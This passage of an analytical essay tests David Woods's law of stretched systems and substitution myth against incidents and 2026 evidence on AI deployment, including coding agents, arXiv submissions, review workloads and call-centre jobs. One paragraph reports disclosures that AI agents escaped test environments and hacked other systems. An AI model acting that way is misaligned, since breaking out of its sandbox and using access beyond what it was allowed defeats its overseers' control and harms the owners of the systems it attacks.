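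City fire commanders hold crews in reserve for a similar reason. A commander who waits to ask for another crew until she is certain she needs it has usually asked too late. Reserves cost money even on days when nothing happens, so Woods sees a trade-off between graceful extensibility and running a system at its optimum. According to Surfing Complexity, pressure for efficiency moves work closer to the limit in Rasmussen's model, while Woods thinks it makes the system behave worse near the limit.

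### The Mars Climate Orbiter and Knight Capital

Woods's example in the 2002 paper is the Mars Climate Orbiter. In the 1990s NASA adopted a policy of "faster, better, cheaper", under which it flew more missions on smaller budgets. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), the orbiter was to study the Martian climate and relay signals for a second spacecraft, which NASA launched three weeks later. In September 1999 the orbiter flew too low over Mars, and the atmosphere presumably destroyed it.

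The immediate cause was that ground software supplied thruster data in English units when the navigators' calculations required metric ones. According to BTW Media, the investigators also criticised the training, the communication between teams and the software testing, and noted that the team had not made a late correction to the flight path. The team was running three Mars missions at the time. In a later report, the investigation board concluded that the drive to cut costs and schedules had raised the risk on some projects beyond acceptable levels.

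The NASA case strongly supports the claim that pressure uses up margins, but it is weaker evidence that improvements do, because the pressure came from a budget policy and NASA might have cut just as hard without any new technology.

Automated share trading is a better example of technology raising the tempo, because a firm that trades more slowly than its rivals loses business to them. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new trading programme, four weeks after regulators had approved it. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had written software to take part, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. An old function on that server began sending orders continuously. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which set off the old function there too. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million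 orders while trying to fill 212 for its customers. The company first estimated its loss at about $440 million, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later put it at more than $460 million.

A human trader following the same mistaken instructions could not have lost nearly as much in one morning. The speed that made the business competitive also left the staff too little time to understand what was happening. But a fast operation doesn't have to be this fragile, since an automatic cap on orders could have stopped the trading within seconds.

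### Does it deserve to be called a law?

The statement "Every system operates at its capacity" is ambiguous because it could be true by definition or a claim that can be tested. The National Academy of Engineering's *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) draws this distinction by comparing a formula about queues, whose two sides must agree because they are the same quantity seen in two ways, with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, where someone has to measure each side separately and check. If an observer works out a hospital's capacity from how much it is currently doing, the statement is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, she would need to measure capacity and workload separately, before and after an improvement.

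Woods offers no unit for "intensity" either. In 2008, he and John Wreathall proposed plotting how an organisation stretches under rising demand, as engineers plot how a metal bar stretches under load, but none of the cases above includes such a plot. Researchers also picked most of those cases because something had gone wrong, so they would have missed an office where new software simply let people finish the same work and go home earlier.

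The rebound effect in economics is a similar but better-developed idea. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Suppose a driver buys a car that needs half as much fuel per mile and drives 20 per cent further because driving is cheaper. Her fuel use falls by 40 per cent instead of 50, so the rebound has taken a fifth of the expected saving. She would lose the whole saving only if she drove twice as far. The size of the rebound depends on how demand responds, and economists try to measure it case by case. Read literally, the law of stretched systems implies that the rebound always uses up the whole gain. It is more plausible that stretching is strong where many people are waiting, as for surgery, and weak in an office that has to issue the same 500 payslips each month however fast its software becomes.

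The payroll office might cut staff instead, and it is unclear whether the law covers that case. Suppose ten clerks can each handle 10 cases an hour, and together they handle 80. A tool raises each clerk's capacity to 15, and the manager keeps six clerks. The office still handles 80 cases an hour, but it can now handle at most 90, so its spare capacity has halved from 20 cases an hour to 10. Each remaining clerk handles about 13 an hour instead of 8. This fits Hirschhorn's wording, since the system is back near capacity, but it fits Woods's "new intensity and tempo of activity" only for the six who stayed. If both outcomes count, the law can't be used to predict whether a new tool will lead to more output or fewer jobs.

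The law of stretched systems could still be wrong. An organisation under real pressure that kept its new slack for years, or gave it to the staff as shorter hours, would be a counterexample. Cook and Rasmussen describe a partial exception in what they call high-reliability organisations, which may work close to their accepted margin but keep that margin fairly fixed and deliberately limit how much the work can vary. Regulators usually watch these organisations closely, as with American airlines and nuclear power, so outside pressure can apparently help preserve a margin as well as consume one.

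Woods defends his laws as descriptions of regularities, and he and Cook note that several leading researchers, including Rasmussen, had noticed this one independently. Their agreement deserves some weight, because people who study hospitals and people who study wars have little reason to copy one another. But hospitals, armies and space agencies all work under heavy demand, so the agreement supports the law as qualified in Woods and Cook's footnote much better than it supports a law about "every system".

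## What do the two claims imply for forecasts of AI deployment, and does the evidence agree?

If Woods is right, a forecast that AI will take over a task should also cover the new work around that task, the extra volume people will ask for and the new ways things can fail. Evidence from 2026 supports him on volume and, so far, on the new work. There is less evidence on failures. His claim that machines cannot revise their view of a problem looks much weaker now than when he made it.

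### Forecasts as hypotheses about work

People who promote a new technology usually predict what it will do for those who use it. For example, a company might forecast that AI will soon handle 80 per cent of its customers' questions. Woods treats such predictions as hypotheses about work, which observers can check once the technology arrives, and says they are often quite wrong. In *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, he and Dekker describe four common weaknesses in these predictions.

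- The forecast is underspecified. It leaves out who will answer the other 20 per cent, who will correct wrong answers, and whether customers will ask more once asking is easy.
- Several versions of it exist at once. The finance director pictures a smaller payroll, and the support staff picture a day of nothing but angry callers.
- It is ungrounded if it rests on a test of the software's answers and on no study of what support staff do all day.
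- It is overconfident if the company expects the predicted effect and no others.

Forecasters can do better than this even before the technology exists. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. They expected controllers to have less routine work and the same airspace to hold more traffic. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods tested the idea by teaching the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then giving them invented incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure or a cabin losing pressure.

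Controllers who stepped in early had trouble justifying the lost traffic capacity and finding time for the extra work, while those who waited had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse. An automatic alert did not solve this problem, because its threshold was typically too early or too late. The experiment can't show how often real controllers would have faced the problem, but it revealed a job that the planners had left out of their forecast.

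### The second AI gold rush

Woods told McGrath and Rivera that he started his career in the first AI gold rush, in the early 1980s, and hears the same promises in the second. He joked that the new AI must be far more powerful because it has added a letter to become AGI (artificial general intelligence). He grants that the algorithms are different this time. But he says "everybody who thinks they understand the future is wrong", and he calls it "childish stories of little boys" to predict that AI will ruin humanity, bring infinite abundance or eliminate all white-collar jobs.

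Some of his reasons are specific to language models. He thinks that mistakes are inherent in how the models work, that their makers subsidise the models heavily, and that users don't count the cost of the mistakes. He also worries about slop, the mass of AI output that may or may not be reliable. In a power-plant study, he had watched operators struggle to act decisively when they knew that some of their instruments were wrong but not which ones.

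Woods makes forecasts too, so "everybody" would have to include him. According to the show notes for Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, a 2025 interview, he warned that executives will use cheap chatbots to justify cutting staff, and that suppliers will charge the full price once companies depend on them. AI tools wrote the notes, so they are a paraphrase at best. The forecast could easily turn out wrong, for instance if competition between suppliers keeps prices low. It is also much more specific than anything that follows from his two claims.

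In slides for a talk in Norway in December 2025, Woods argued that "more capabilities mean larger consequences when software agents misbehave". This is a claim about the size of each failure, not the number of failures. If a better agent makes one serious mistake per thousand tasks where the old one made ten, and each mistake does five times the damage, the damage per thousand tasks halves.

### Three predictions

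Woods's two claims imply three things about a workplace that adopts AI. People will do less of the task themselves and spend more time directing and reviewing the machine. Where demand or management pressure is strong, much of the gain will go into doing more work. And some failures will be of a new kind. Someone who believed in simple substitution would instead expect the same output from fewer people, with fewer of the old errors.

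Software companies have gone furthest in moving people from doing the work to directing and reviewing it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), engineers there increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. The same shift happens outside offices. Waymo has a team to advise its driverless taxis in situations they can't handle, and it pays others to go out and deal with cars that can't move because a passenger left a door ajar.

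An engineer who supervises several coding agents may face the same dilemma as the air traffic controllers. She loses the speed she wanted from an agent if she interrupts it early, but if she waits until the tests fail, she must sort out several hours of work that she has not read.

However, directing will not necessarily remain human work. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is even roughly right, machines began to take over some of the directing within months, and the prediction may describe a temporary stage.

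Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect reviewing to become the bottleneck. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on human time. Companies then have a reason to deploy unchecked work, because they keep the gains and share the risks with everyone else. They also think that automating junior jobs will reduce the supply of future experts who could do the checking, which extends Woods's old worry about pilots who no longer fly by hand to a whole profession. Their argument is economic theory, though, and they present it with their own forecast that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months.

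*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, which closely fits the law of stretched systems. But the firm had already decided to use AI for volume, so the study can't show how many others would make the same choice.

The extra activity does not always lead to more output for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A forecast that releases would also rise by 180 per cent would have overestimated the increase by a factor of six.

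The gap has at least two possible explanations. Testing, approval and other later steps may have held the code back, or the additional code may have been worth less. Woods would probably favour the first. He complained to McGrath and Rivera that people still think software is "just coding", when somebody also has to operate it and keep it running while everything it connects to changes. The figures alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. But they do suggest a limit on the law of stretched systems, since an organisation can use all of a new tool's speed and get only a modest increase in what it delivers.

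Scientific publishing shows what happens to the people who receive the work. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the monthly number two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced a limit of two papers per submitter per month from 1 October, as a stopgap in response to AI. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose to 42,152 in October.

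The researchers benefited from the faster tool, while the moderators had to handle the queue. The cap also shows that an organisation can try to protect its spare capacity. It did not stop the growth, but October might have been worse without it.

These figures support the prediction that people will produce more, but they don't measure working hours or show whether people found their days more intense.

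**New failures.** He and colleagues found no rise in the share of code changes that developers later reverted, which counts against the expectation that faster work must be sloppier. But if that share stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals doubles too. A team that used to revert three of its 100 changes a week would now revert six of 200, and someone has to deal with all six. Woods's claim, however, is about new kinds of failure, and this is more of an old kind.

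OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on planned European investigations. An ordinary program that fails a test does not break out of the test environment. This is the sort of case Woods had in mind in Norway, because an agent that was worse at hacking could not have done it.

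In a less direct example, AI has become good at finding security flaws, so organisations are racing to fix them, and hurried fixes can break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. Several other organisations had outages that week, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

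As with the eighteen aviation cases, these examples show that new kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are.

### Can software do the reviewing as well?

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, presents the strongest challenge to the idea that people will move into reviewing. Before a large company buys or builds software, specialists check the plan's security, contracts, costs and so on. Canale argues that the company needs the decisions and the evidence behind them, but does not need people to do every check.

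Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each of which had to pass through a series of reviews. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did 95 per cent of reviews correctly and completed 77 per cent of projects without a mistake. The weakest, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, did 74 per cent of reviews correctly but completed only 25 per cent of projects without a mistake. An ordinary rule-following program did every review correctly, because he had supplied it with the rules and with organised facts. The test therefore shows that software can do well-specified reviews, but not that it can find the facts in a real company's documents and emails, which may be most of the job.

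Canale's more useful contribution is a way to count the human work that remains:

human hours = cases × (share of exceptions × hours per exception + share of ordinary cases × hours per ordinary case + rework per case) + upkeep

Exceptions are the cases the software passes to a person, and upkeep is the time people spend maintaining the system. In one of Canale's invented examples, a team handles 100 architecture reviews a month, which take an average of 36 hours each. The software passes 18 of the 100 to a person, and these were always the hard ones, taking 72 hours each. The table shows the same team under three of his sets of assumptions.

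| | Hours per exception | Hours per ordinary case | Rework per case | Upkeep per month | Total human hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 72 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Software also speeds up the exceptions | 36 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 943 |
| Exceptions take as long as before | 72 | 3.6 | 0 | 120 | 1,711 |
| Exceptions get harder and checking takes longer | 108 | 12.6 | 2 | 240 | 3,417 |

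The software handles 82 per cent of the cases in each of the last three rows, yet the reduction in human work ranges from 74 per cent to 5 per cent. When Canale applies the most pessimistic assumptions to all nine of his imaginary teams, total human work rises from the equivalent of 140 full-time workers to 169. A success rate alone is therefore of little use for predicting how much labour a company will save.

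Canale and Woods disagree less than they first appear to. Canale expects much more replacement than Woods does, but his formula counts the work that a believer in the substitution myth would leave out. The formula also gives Woods's claim a quantity it has lacked, one that a company could measure before and after it installs a machine. If several companies measured it and found almost no exceptions, rework or upkeep, that would be strong evidence against Woods's claim.

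### Do machines reframe?

Woods has a further reason to want people in charge. He told McGrath and Rivera that "machines don't reframe", meaning that they don't revise their model when it no longer fits the world. MCAS, the software that kept pushing down the nose of the 737 MAX, is an example. He does not think reframing is easy for people. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, debris was hitting shuttles with a hundred times the energy NASA had analysed, and managers explained it away. But he says people can reframe, and that nobody has ever tried to build a machine to do it.

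A cryptography puzzle that an AI solved in 2026 is awkward for this view, because the people working on it had stuck to a mistaken model of the problem and the AI had not. Some widely used American encryption standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a back door. An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal Claude model found, in under half an hour, that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the clock.

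The results in mathematics are even harder to reconcile with Woods's view. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI is doing much more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. To settle so many problems that had defeated experts, it probably had to abandon approaches that weren't working, at least sometimes.

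The claim that machines don't reframe no longer holds in general, but it may still hold where no quick test can show the machine that it is wrong. A mathematician's AI has such a test, because a proof with a gap fails when someone checks it. MCAS had none, and neither does an agent carrying out a reasonable plan for a customer whose circumstances changed yesterday. AI is also less impressive at some other judgements that have no quick test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. This is only indirect support, because picking good proposals isn't the same skill as noticing that the world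 has changed.

Woods's two main claims don't depend on whether a machine can reframe as well as a person. A machine that could reframe as well as any pilot would still change what the pilot does, and an airline could still use it to fly more often. The claims also don't imply anything about how fast AI will improve. Woods's doubts about the gold rush are a separate judgement, so readers can reject them and still accept the two claims.

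### Call centres and the number of jobs

Call centres are the workplaces that people most often expect AI to empty. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put global call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

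The figures for the Philippines, which has a large call centre industry, are different. Contact centres and related firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because one is global and the other national, the Philippine total includes office work other than answering phones, and companies may still be moving jobs there from richer countries.

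The global decline counts against the prediction, based on the law of stretched systems, that demand will always grow enough to save the jobs. If cheaper answers have led customers to ask more questions, chatbots may be handling the additional ones. The decline alone refutes neither of Woods's claims, since both are compatible with job losses.

Woods's two claims offer little help in forecasting how many call centre jobs will exist in 2030. A forecaster would need estimates of what the software can do, what it costs and how many more questions customers will ask when answers are easier to get. The claims are more relevant to the work of the remaining staff, who may now get mostly the calls that the chatbot failed to resolve. She could check this by comparing the calls staff handled before and after the chatbots arrived, but not from employment totals.
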